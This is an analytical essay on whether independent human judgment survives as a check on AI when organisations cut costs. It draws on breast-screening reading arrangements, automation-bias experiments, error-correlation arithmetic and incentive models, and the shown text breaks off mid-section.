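# Can independent human judgment survive as a check on AI when organisations must cut costs?

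## What it means to judge before seeing the AI's answer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) often means that a person checks the software's answer before anyone acts on it. The check is most useful when the person can catch the software's errors. One way to protect that ability is to have the person form and record a judgment before seeing the AI's output or another person's verdict, which is what "independent judgment" means here. Independent judgment takes paid human time, which organisations often buy AI to save.

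Much of the evidence on whether independent judgment lasts comes from breast screening. Screening programmes invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Radiologists or specially trained radiographers, known as readers, search the images for signs of cancer. Nearly all the women are healthy, the work is repetitive, and experienced readers are scarce. Unlike most office work, screening requires readers to record a verdict on every case, and many of the cancers they miss come to light within a few years.

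### One mammogram, five arrangements

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a small cancer in her left breast. It shows on her mammogram only as a slight distortion of the tissue, and the clinic's AI system wrongly gives the mammogram a low score for suspicion. Whether anyone notices the error depends on how the clinic has arranged for mammograms to be read.

In *double reading*, two people each examine her images without help from software. This is standard in Europe, while American clinics normally use a single reader (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). If the first reader passes the images as normal and the second flags the distortion, the programme needs a rule for resolving the disagreement. German sites hold a consensus conference with both readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation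 of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12 such sites. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme calls this step arbitration and lets each service use either a third reader or a small panel. English services can also choose whether to hide the first reader's verdict from the second.

In a *second-reader design*, a person studies the images and reaches a verdict before seeing the software's marks. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the American regulator's guidance for makers of detection software, sets out this sequence for testing such products. Our reader has flagged the distortion and now finds that the software has marked nothing there. The reader can keep the flag or drop it. Unless the clinic also employs another reader, this person alone chooses between their own opinion and the software's.

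In *concurrent reading*, the radiologist sees the AI's output from the start. If the AI has not marked the left breast, the radiologist knows this while forming a first impression. There is no earlier judgment to compare with the final one, so a disagreement with the AI can disappear before anyone records it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found two that worked this way. In both, the radiologists alone made the decision.

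With *AI as independent reader*, the software replaces one of the two human readers and casts a vote. It and the remaining reader each reach a verdict without seeing the other's. If the reader flags the distortion and the software does not, the case goes to another radiologist or a consensus meeting in most of the designs that Sossavi and colleagues describe. A cheaper version skips arbitration and recalls the woman whenever either vote is positive. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested another variant, in which the AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both find nothing. But if the remaining reader also misses the distortion, both votes are negative and the case closes.

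Readers in this arrangement also stop being independent once a dispute begins. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of AI as an independent reader, participants in the consensus discussion could see the AI's findings (Diagnostic Imaging, 2023). They seem to have relied on the software's flags differently than on a colleague's, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a trade-press report on a later analysis.

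In *triage*, the software sorts the cases before anyone reads them, and the score decides how many people look. Under the versions that Sossavi and colleagues call gatekeeping, the software closes low-scoring cases like our woman's as normal, and no radiologist opens the images. Gatekeeping removed between 20 and 70 per cent of examinations in this way. Some versions also recall the highest-scoring women automatically. A milder form, which the Swedish MASAI trial used, gives every examination at least one human reader and the highest scores two. Gatekeeping has no step for resolving disagreement about a low-scoring case, since nobody who could disagree with the software has looked at it.

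### How programmes score a reading

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, alone or with a machine, distinguishes women with cancer from healthy women. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reading flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it passes as normal. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used old screening mammograms from 379 women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. The original screening had recalled 232 women in the cancer group, a sensitivity of 61 per cent, and passed 373 of the healthy women as normal, a specificity of 98 per cent. Either figure is easy to improve at the other's expense. For example, a clinic that recalled every woman would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero.

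The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the programme calls back for further tests. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, it was 4.4 per cent, or 3,642 recalls from 83,265 examinations. Those recalls led to 712 cancer diagnoses, so about four in five of the recalled women did not have cancer.

A programme cannot tell from these figures, at the time, whom it has missed. It has to wait for interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Our woman would be counted if everybody passed her images and she found a lump the following spring. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent at screening,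 so the count overstates the readers' errors. It is still the best available warning that a cheaper way of reading has let more cancers through, although it comes years after the programme saves the money.

### What cost-cutting can remove

A clinic that wants more readings for each salary can drop the second reader, show the first reader the AI's answer at once so that they no longer judge the case before seeing it, or cut the time spent on each case. It can make each of these changes without the others, and any of them still leaves a "human in the loop".

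| Arrangement | People who read the case | Does a person judge before seeing the AI's answer? | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two | Yes; there is no AI | Two full readings |
| Second-reader design | One or two | Yes | A full reading, then a review of the AI's marks |
| Concurrent reading | One or two | No | One pass with the marks in view |
| AI as independent reader | One, and more if the verdicts differ | Yes | One full reading, plus any arbitration |
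| Triage | None, one or two, depending on the score | Only if the sorting stays hidden | None for cases that the AI closes |

The second person is the largest cost. Karin Dembrower, who led the ScreenTrustCAD study, and her colleagues estimated that replacing one radiologist with AI when screening 100,000 women would save 100,000 readings and add only 1,562 consensus discussions, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

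The benefit of judging before seeing the AI's answer is harder to value in money. It protects against anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgment, whether that answer came from a machine, a colleague or an old report. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment would have been better. A reader who passes over the distortion because the software did not mark it shows this bias as much as one who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. Five radiology societies warn in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that automation bias can weaken readers' ability to exercise oversight.

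Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study suggests how much an AI's answer can sway radiologists. Their radiologists read the 758 examinations without AI and then, six weeks later, with the AI's scores and marks on display. Sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 per cent, and specificity rose from 67 to 86 per cent. Readers gave way on distortions like our woman's, among other signs. First readers had flagged 100 examinations with a distortion, and they withdrew 29 of those flags when they could see the AI's results. Withdrawing the flag was correct in 23 cases, but the other six women had cancer. Nobody reread the images without AI for comparison, so some of these reversals may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people rereading hard images. But overall, the readers moved towards the AI's own balance of sensitivity and specificity, as one would expect if they were relying on it.

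Second-reader software is meant to change some verdicts, so revising one after seeing the AI's answer is not necessarily a fault. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explaining their revisions cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence had changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts clinicians who form hypotheses first and treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence with clinicians who anchor on the output and defer to it when it conflicts with their own view. The contrast is conceptual, and Sánchez does not claim to have observed two such groups. Recording a doctor's first verdict at least makes it possible to see whether the doctor weighed the output as evidence or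 deferred to it.

Radiologists can also pick up clues about a case even when a clinic hides the AI's marks. Half the women in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer, against well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Nobody told the readers this, yet even without AI they flagged far more women, both with and without cancer, than the original screeners had. The researchers think the readers gradually sensed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for flagging it. If so, a radiologist who knows whether triage rated a case high-risk or low-risk already knows part of the AI's answer.

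The most direct saving from concurrent reading is time per case. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, suggest that software had not caught on as a second reader of lung scans because it requires two rounds of work: the radiologist reads the whole scan, then goes back over it to assess the marks. Concurrent reading removes the first round. When trained radiographers, rather than software, supplied the marks, mean reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes a scan, and the radiologists found more of the nodules. In the mammography experiment, the mean time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Reading time alone is not enough to tell whether the aid has spared readers useless searching or they have stopped searching.

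A clinic could make all three cuts using features that already exist. In MASAI, every examination below the top score had a single reader. In the German study, the viewer put a "normal" tag on the worklist before the radiologist opened the images, and offered a separate list of tagged cases to read one after another. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those without a prediction, though the tagged ones were presumably easier. Neither study combined all these features, because the German sites kept two readers and MASAI showed no marks on its lower-scoring cases. A clinic that did combine them would still have a qualified radiologist sign every report.

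### On paper and in practice

A procedure can require a second judgment without ensuring that it is independent. Breast screening in England requires two readers, but hiding the first reader's decision from the second is optional in the software. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined how 43 English centres used that option for 1,119,191 women who attended between 2012 and 2014. Every woman had two readers, but the system hid the first decision from the second reader for only 34.2 per cent of the women.

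When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if the first decision was hidden and in 33.0 per cent if it was visible. When the first reader had found nothing, visibility made almost no difference. These figures are observational, and centres that hid the verdict may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues found no clear effect of visibility on cancer detection, but they did find that some agreement between the two readers was conformity. When the second reader conforms to a recall decision, the woman is recalled without the arbitration that a disagreement would have triggered.

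Even in the hidden condition, paper notes could reveal the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues thought readers seldom looked, because a high-volume service left them little time to check the notes. Time pressure may therefore occasionally, if unintentionally, protect independence.

In north-east Scotland the second reader begins without the first reader's opinion but can choose to reveal it. De Vries and colleagues could not tell from the records who had done so, but they found that second readers agreed more often with more experienced colleagues and less often with less experienced ones. They infer that these second readers were not forming their opinions alone. A programme's rules are therefore a poor guide to how many independent judgments it is getting. Neither service used AI, and neither study followed the readers as targets rose, so this is not evidence that pressure reduced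 their independence.

### A question that evidence can answer

Throughput is the number of cases an organisation gets through for a given amount of staff time. Comparing protocols from before and after an organisation starts rewarding throughput shows whether the written procedure still requires independent judgment. Checking whether readers still exercise it in practice requires records of whether they saved a verdict before the AI's output appeared, how long they looked at each case, how often their verdicts differed from the AI's, and how well they did on the cases it got wrong.

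Independent judgment survives as a check on AI if people keep judging for themselves under pressure to cut costs, and if their judgments still catch errors. A reader who enters a verdict in two seconds just to unlock the AI's answer has followed the protocol but has not provided an independent check.

Erosion means the independent judgment shrinks or disappears without anyone having shown that outcomes stayed as good. Managers may openly delete the step to save money, or it may stay in the protocol while readers learn to work around it.

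Justified replacement means that the independent judgment was removed and outcomes did not suffer. The category matters because a human check that adds nothing wastes radiologists' time and money, and treating every removal as a loss would settle the question in advance. But it is hard to show that outcomes did not suffer. Researchers usually test for non-inferiority, which means ruling out a loss larger than a margin fixed beforehand. Eisemann and colleagues set the margin at a cancer detection rate 10 per cent below that of ordinary double reading. Their comparison group detected 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, so a loss of that size would mean 57 fewer cancers detected per 100,000 women screened. Their own result was far better than the margin, but a replacement that only just passed such a test could do real harm. Averages from a period when the software worked well also do not measure how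 many errors an independent reader would have caught after a faulty update.

The same test applies to scalable oversight, which is AI safety researchers' term for methods meant to let people supervise AI when its work is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. In mammography, the problem is much more the volume of work than its difficulty, since a trained reader can still judge an image without help.

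Screening programmes also face less competitive pressure than many firms that now use AI. Many are public bodies, strained more by staff shortages and budgets than by competitors. If independent reading declines even there, that is a bad sign for companies that must compete on price. Its survival in screening, however, may depend on a public mandate that those companies lack.

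## What an independent judgment is worth, and to whom

A second judgment helps only with the cases that the first one got wrong. If a radiologist and an AI system miss the same cancers, the clinic pays for two readings but catches no more cancers than it would with one. The value of a person's independent judgment therefore depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong about the same cases. It also depends on who suffers from the errors, because the clinic pays for the extra reading but may lose little when a cancer is missed.

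### The chance that both judges miss

Let a be the share of cancers that one judge misses and b the share that the other misses. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss a particular cancer is a times b. The overlap is usually larger, because a faint tumour tends to be hard for everyone to see. The error correlation, r, measures this excess. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two judges miss exactly the same cancers.

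To derive the formula, give each judge a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, ab, plus the covariance of the two scores. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability a has a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)). So:

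chance that both miss = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same relationship for medical tests in general, where statisticians call r the phi coefficient.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, and each judge misses a quarter of the cancers. These round numbers are illustrative.

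| Error correlation (r) | Chance that both miss | Cancers that both miss, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 94 |
| 1 | 25% | 150 |

In real screening data, r seems to be near the middle of this range. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran an AI system over 249,402 old Danish examinations, which included 2,033 cancers. The first human reader had caught 63.5 per cent of the cancers and the AI, with its threshold set to match, caught 63.6 per cent, but they disagreed on 23 per cent. About 25 per cent were therefore missed by both, compared with 13 per cent if their errors had been unrelated, so r is about 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.54 for *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study of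 new cancers in the opposite breast, in which the radiologists and the AI both missed 145 of 454 cancers.

The correlation falls short of 1 partly because people and AI tend to miss different tumours. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that only one of the two caught. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those people missed.

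The Danish readers judged the images without any AI, so independence achieves an r of roughly 0.5. An r of 0 is probably unrealistic when the reader and the software work from the same image. But independence can keep r from rising further. For example, r would rise if readers dropped their own suspicions whenever the software found nothing.

Independence also makes agreement more informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1 per cent. If the doctor copied the AI's flag, the probability would still be 6.5 per cent.

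### False alarms

The formula counts a cancer as caught if either judge flags it. If a programme recalls every woman whom either judge flags, unrelated errors do harm by increasing the number of healthy women recalled. If each judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 99,400 healthy women, the programme recalls about 2,980 of them when the judges flag the same women and about 5,870 when their false alarms are unrelated.

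That is why programmes pay for arbitration. In the Danish data, recalling every woman whom either reader found suspicious would have meant calling back about 4.1 per cent of women, compared with 2.7 per cent with arbitration. Arbitration took 7,438 third readings over four years, and the arbitrators passed as normal about 9 per cent of the cancers that reached them. An independent judgment therefore takes up arbitrators' time as well as the reader's, and a programme catches slightly fewer cancers than the formula suggests.

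### Who pays and who benefits

An organisation that looks only at its own accounts will keep the independent judgment if:

payment for it + (share of harm borne × harm averted) ≥ its cost

The payment is the amount an insurer or government adds to the fee for the judgment. The share of harm borne is the part of a patient's loss that falls on the organisation, through lawsuits, lost contracts, later treatment at its own expense or any other means.

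Suppose, again for illustration, that reducing r from 0.5 to 0 costs $10 a case, including the extra arbitration. For 100,000 women, that is $1 million to prevent about 56 missed cancers. With no separate payment, the organisation breaks even only if each missed cancer costs it about $17,800. If an insurer paid $4 a case towards the separate reading, this break-even cost would fall to about $10,700. Reducing r from 0.8 to 0.5 is more realistic, but the same money would prevent only about 34 missed cancers, and the break-even cost without the insurer's payment would rise to about $29,600.

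Suppose that a missed cancer does $200,000 worth of harm, most of it to the woman and her family. Preventing 56 misses is worth over $11 million, so for society the $1 million is well spent. But a clinic that bears less than about 9 per cent of the harm saves money by dropping the independent reading. The share that clinics bear depends on payment and liability rules, which vary a great deal.

Managers can be perfectly well informed and still make this choice, and the delay before interval cancers appear makes it more likely.

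### Rewarding speed

An organisation that wants to keep independent judgment still has to get its staff to supply it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard economic treatment of this problem, studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Paying for output then encourages work in general, but it also steers the worker's attention towards whatever the employer measures. One of the paper's examples is a factory that pays by the piece and gets more pieces of worse quality.

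In a simple version, where the worker does not mind risk and output is measured without error, the best piece rate is the value of an extra unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. For a radiologist, the measured effort is throughput and the unmeasured effort is vigilance. Suppose an extra unit of effort on throughput is worth $5 to the clinic but displaces half a unit of vigilance, and a full unit of vigilance is worth $12. The best piece rate is then $5 − $6, or −$1, so the clinic should not reward speed at all, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

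Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is worthless without its unmeasured part. If workers can shift effort freely between the measured and unmeasured parts, a fixed wage is better than any piece rate. People will do some work without extra pay, and on a fixed wage they have no reason to resist instructions about how to divide their effort, but even a small bonus for the measured part gives them a reason to resist.

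Their analysis suggests two remedies besides a fixed wage. When performance is hard to judge, an employer can impose constraints, such as a limit on readings per hour, in place of rewards. An employer can also split the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks for incentive pay and another does the rest on a salary. For example, a clinic might keep its independent readers off the bonus scheme that covers everyone else.

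### Checking a verdict and checking a look

Recording the reader's judgment before they see the AI's output partly gets around the measurement problem. Software can withhold the output until the reader has saved a verdict, and an auditor can confirm the order from the time stamps for every case at almost no cost. The time stamps don't show whether the reader looked carefully, and neither does overall accuracy, because someone who entered "normal" for all 100,000 women without opening an image would be right 99,400 times.

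The saved verdicts become informative in large numbers, once the missed cancers come to light. Kühl and colleagues could compare people with AI years afterwards only because the Danish programme had kept each reader's separate decision. Evidence about a single reader builds up slowly. On the assumptions above, someone who reads 10,000 mammograms a year would see about 60 cancers, 15 of which the AI would miss. At an r of 0.5, an attentive reader would catch five or six of those 15, while a reader who always followed the AI would catch none. Separating a good reader from a mediocre one, though, would take years of records.

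Paying readers for accuracy becomes less effective as the AI improves, because a reader's vigilance changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is seldom wrong, a reader who accepts all its answers earns nearly the full reward. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. In the simplest version of their model, catching half of the AI's errors requires a reward of 5 units per correct answer if the AI errs one time in ten, and 500 units if it errs one time in a thousand.

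Their solution is for the employer to plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of cases, and to pay the worker a bonus for each planted error corrected. Effort then depends on how common the planted errors are and on the size of the bonus, not on the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in one case in 20 and a bonus of 10 units, the same worker catches half of them, at an average cost of a quarter of a unit per case. However, the planted errors have to look like natural ones, and a hospital would have to make sure none of them affected a patient's care.

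Another, less comfortable option is to invest less in the AI's reliability. Athey, Bryan and Gans show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that this may be better for an organisation that needs human effort, because people try harder when their own work matters more.

### Which cases to give to people

So far the person has looked at every case, but an organisation could instead let the AI decide some cases alone and spend human time on the others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out when this is better than showing people the AI's advice on every case.

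The AI gives a probability, x, that a statement is true. The probability is calibrated, which means that of the statements it rates at 80 per cent, 80 per cent are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1−x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The designer should let the AI decide wherever V(x) is lower than the AI's accuracy. A perfectly rational person who sees the AI's advice would never do worse than the AI, since they could always follow it. So automating some cases is better than advising on all of them only because real people sometimes reject good advice when they should follow it.

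To estimate V, the researchers asked 1,501 American adults to check 30 statements each. Participants could search the web and see the probabilities given by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were right 62 per cent of the time when the AI's probability was 50 per cent, but did worse than the AI alone when it was below about 33 per cent or above about 69 per cent. A second experiment, with new participants and 80,000 judgments, tested designs based on these results.

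| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with AI advice on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people without its advice | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people with its advice | 74.9% |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable. People who never saw the AI's estimates for the uncertain statements judged them about as well as people who did. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reports that Nikhil Agarwal and other co-authors had earlier reached a similar conclusion about dividing cases between radiologists and AI.

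Participants made mistakes mostly because they were overconfident in their own findings. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. They also tried less hard when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50 per cent.

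Agarwal and colleagues also asked whether a system could gain by collecting people's own assessments and combining them with the AI's. The best such combination reached 75.3 per cent, hardly better than the 74.9 per cent of their preferred design. But people had already seen the AI's probability when they made these assessments, so the result does not show how much a judgment recorded beforehand would add.

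For oversight, the more serious limitation is that nobody checks the AI when it is confident. Near the upper cut-off, the AI is wrong about almost a third of the statements it decides alone. The design allows these errors because people would have made more on average, and it treats all errors as equally bad. In a cancer clinic, where missing a cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm, the cut-offs would have to change.

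### When the AI is much better than the person

The case against independence gets stronger as the AI improves. Suppose the person still misses a quarter of the 600 cancers but the AI now misses only 1 per cent, or six. Even if their errors were unrelated, the person would catch only four or five of those six. At $10 a case, each extra cancer caught would cost about $222,000. The person would also raise false alarms that someone would have to resolve. Many health systems could save more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

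In an August 2026 update to their fact-checking work, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, using web search, and predicted the results from the earlier participants' behaviour. The new model alone gets 86.4 per cent of statements right. Letting people decide every case with its advice would lower that to 83.0 per cent. The best design still assigns 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent, but its advantage over full automation shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

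How soon a person stops being useful depends on whether they know things that the AI does not. Amin and colleagues model this overlap in knowledge as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They assume that people treat the AI's opinion as separate evidence even when it rests on the same facts, and so count those facts twice. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI's advice helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI's advice makes people's judgments worse, and only a stronger AI's advice helps. When it is large, advice never helps, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs best unless people get better at using its advice. The fact-checkers could search the web while GPT-4o could not, which gave them evidence of their own. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same mammogram have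 much less separate evidence to combine.

Showing the AI's answer first does not always do harm, either. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study rational people who see AI advice and then decide how much further investigation is worth the effort. The advice never makes their decisions worse on average if there are only two possible truths, such as cancer and no cancer, but it can if there are three or more. In one example, a patient may have a mild condition, a severe one, or one for which treatment is dangerous, and the advice makes the doctor confident enough to skip a test that was worth doing. For a simple recall decision, then, the argument for judging before seeing the AI's answer has to rest on anchoring, carelessness or bad incentives.

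An accurate AI can also become less accurate. Suppose that in one year out of ten a faulty update raises its miss rate from 1 per cent to 25 per cent, and nobody notices until the year is over. In that year an independent reader would catch about 112 cancers that the AI missed. Averaged over the decade, the reader catches about 15 a year, and the cost per cancer caught falls from $222,000 to about $65,000. Most of the value of an independent judgment in this example comes from the bad year.

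### What the models predict and what they assume

If the models are right, organisations under cost pressure will keep independent judgment where someone pays for it separately or where they bear the cost of missed errors. Elsewhere they will tend to remove it, starting with the cases on which the AI is most confident. Where a rule requires reviewers to record a verdict but managers reward throughput, reviewers will probably keep recording verdicts while giving each case less attention. Better AI will probably speed up these changes, because reviewers will find fewer errors in each year of reading to justify its cost.

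These predictions depend on strong assumptions about people. The workers in Yin and colleagues' model care only about money and effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who willingly do some work without a bonus, but neither model includes a radiologist's conscience or fear of missing a cancer. If such motives are strong, people could stay vigilant long after the incentives to do so are gone. The break-even condition also leaves out regulation, and a public programme may count harm to patients as its own loss.

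The models also assume that somebody knows the error rates and how the errors overlap. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that, without knowledge of the joint errors, any fixed rule for combining two calibrated predictions will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same judge. An organisation needs cases that the person and the AI judged separately to learn how their errors overlap. If it stops collecting independent verdicts, it also stops getting the data that could show whether stopping was a mistake.

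## Experiments on whether people judge before or after AI advice

If people follow the AI, they will miss what it misses, and the correlation between their errors and the AI's will rise. Experiments can test whether people follow the AI less when they answer before seeing its advice, and how much time the extra step takes.

### Nineteen radiologists and forty dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared judging before seeing AI advice with judging after. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before revealing the output, and could then revise their answer. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle next to any that reached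 60 per cent. The correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier, and the researchers favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

The final answers matched the AI's on 91 per cent of findings in the AI-first group and 89 per cent in the group that judged first. The gap looks small because most findings are absent and nobody marks them. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first readers marked it as present 71 per cent of the time, and readers who judged first did so 65 per cent of the time. The clearest evidence that the triangle itself swayed people comes from findings close to the 60 per cent line. The AI's confidence is nearly the same just above and just below the line, but only the findings above it get a triangle. AI-first readers marked 20 per cent of the findings just below the line and 48 per cent of those just above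 it. Among readers who judged first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent.

The triangles had much less effect when a finding called for immediate care. AI-first readers accepted 67 per cent of those flags, and the other readers accepted 65 per cent. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Perhaps people look more carefully for themselves when an animal's life may depend on it.

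AI-first readers agreed with the AI more than the other group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This barely improved their accuracy, which was 91 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the other group. The AI alone scored 94 per cent.

Readers who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They called its advice useful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the AI-first group, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They were also less inclined to want a colleague's opinion after marking something the AI had not flagged.

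The mean time per image was 189 seconds in one group and 191 in the other. If that held generally, showing the AI's answer at once would save an organisation almost nothing, so the cost side of the break-even condition would be close to zero. Even a clinic that bears hardly any of the harm from missed cancers could then afford to have its readers judge first.

Nineteen people are too few to establish that judging first takes no extra time. The fastest averaged little more than a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so the result depends heavily on who happened to be in which group. Going by the standard errors that Fogliato and colleagues report, the true difference could plausibly be 80 seconds in either direction, which is over 40 per cent of the average time. The readers who judged first may also have lost no time because they often looked only briefly at the AI's output. And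 working through 33 findings takes minutes in any order, whereas a screening mammogram takes perhaps 20 or 30 seconds, so a few seconds spent saving a verdict and opening the AI's marks would add noticeably to the reading time. Those who judged first were also less likely to feel that the AI had made them faster, rating this 2.5 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the others.

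### When the AI misses a cancer

The veterinary study contained too few AI errors to show much about how badly a wrong answer can mislead an expert. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, built a test set with many. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI's marks displayed. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, missing 14 cancers and marking something on the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

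On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it, which means the typical reader caught five or six cancers instead of ten. Readers' gaze also settled on a spot slightly less often in these cases, at 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47.

That is a fall of only about 6 per cent, which seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detected cancers. I suspect readers often looked at the right place and then dismissed what they saw, but the published figures don't separate those cases from ones where readers never looked there.

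The healthy women make the result harder to interpret. For the 14 whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21 per cent without its advice to 39 per cent with it. One explanation is that each mark came with a score, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without the AI, and only two did so with it. Another explanation is that the readers simply called back fewer women the second time, which would also explain part of the lost sensitivity. This is hard to rule out because no group read the cases twice without AI, but the eye-tracking data count against it somewhat. The researchers told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that readers' gaze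 changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

The readers had little experience with AI, and all of the marks came from one company's product. Still, an earlier mammography experiment had similar results. Dratsch and colleagues concluded that incorrect advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). Long experience is therefore not enough protection, though it may help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, once alone and once with AI. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The AI improved estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct judgment.

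None of these three experiments compared judging before AI advice with judging after it, but they show how much independent judgment there is to protect. Before seeing the AI's marks, the NHS readers could find most of the cancers it had missed, and saving their first verdicts would have put those detections on record. Readers might still change a saved verdict after the AI found nothing, though the veterinary radiologists nearly always kept theirs.

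### When the AI is right

People can also lose accuracy by giving the AI too little weight. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Diagnoses by five chest specialists served as the standard.

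The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their average performance, while giving them the clinical history did. The AI's predictions improved performance when they were very confident and worsened it when they were uncertain. Radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two sources of evidence:

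log odds of disease = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (own evidence)

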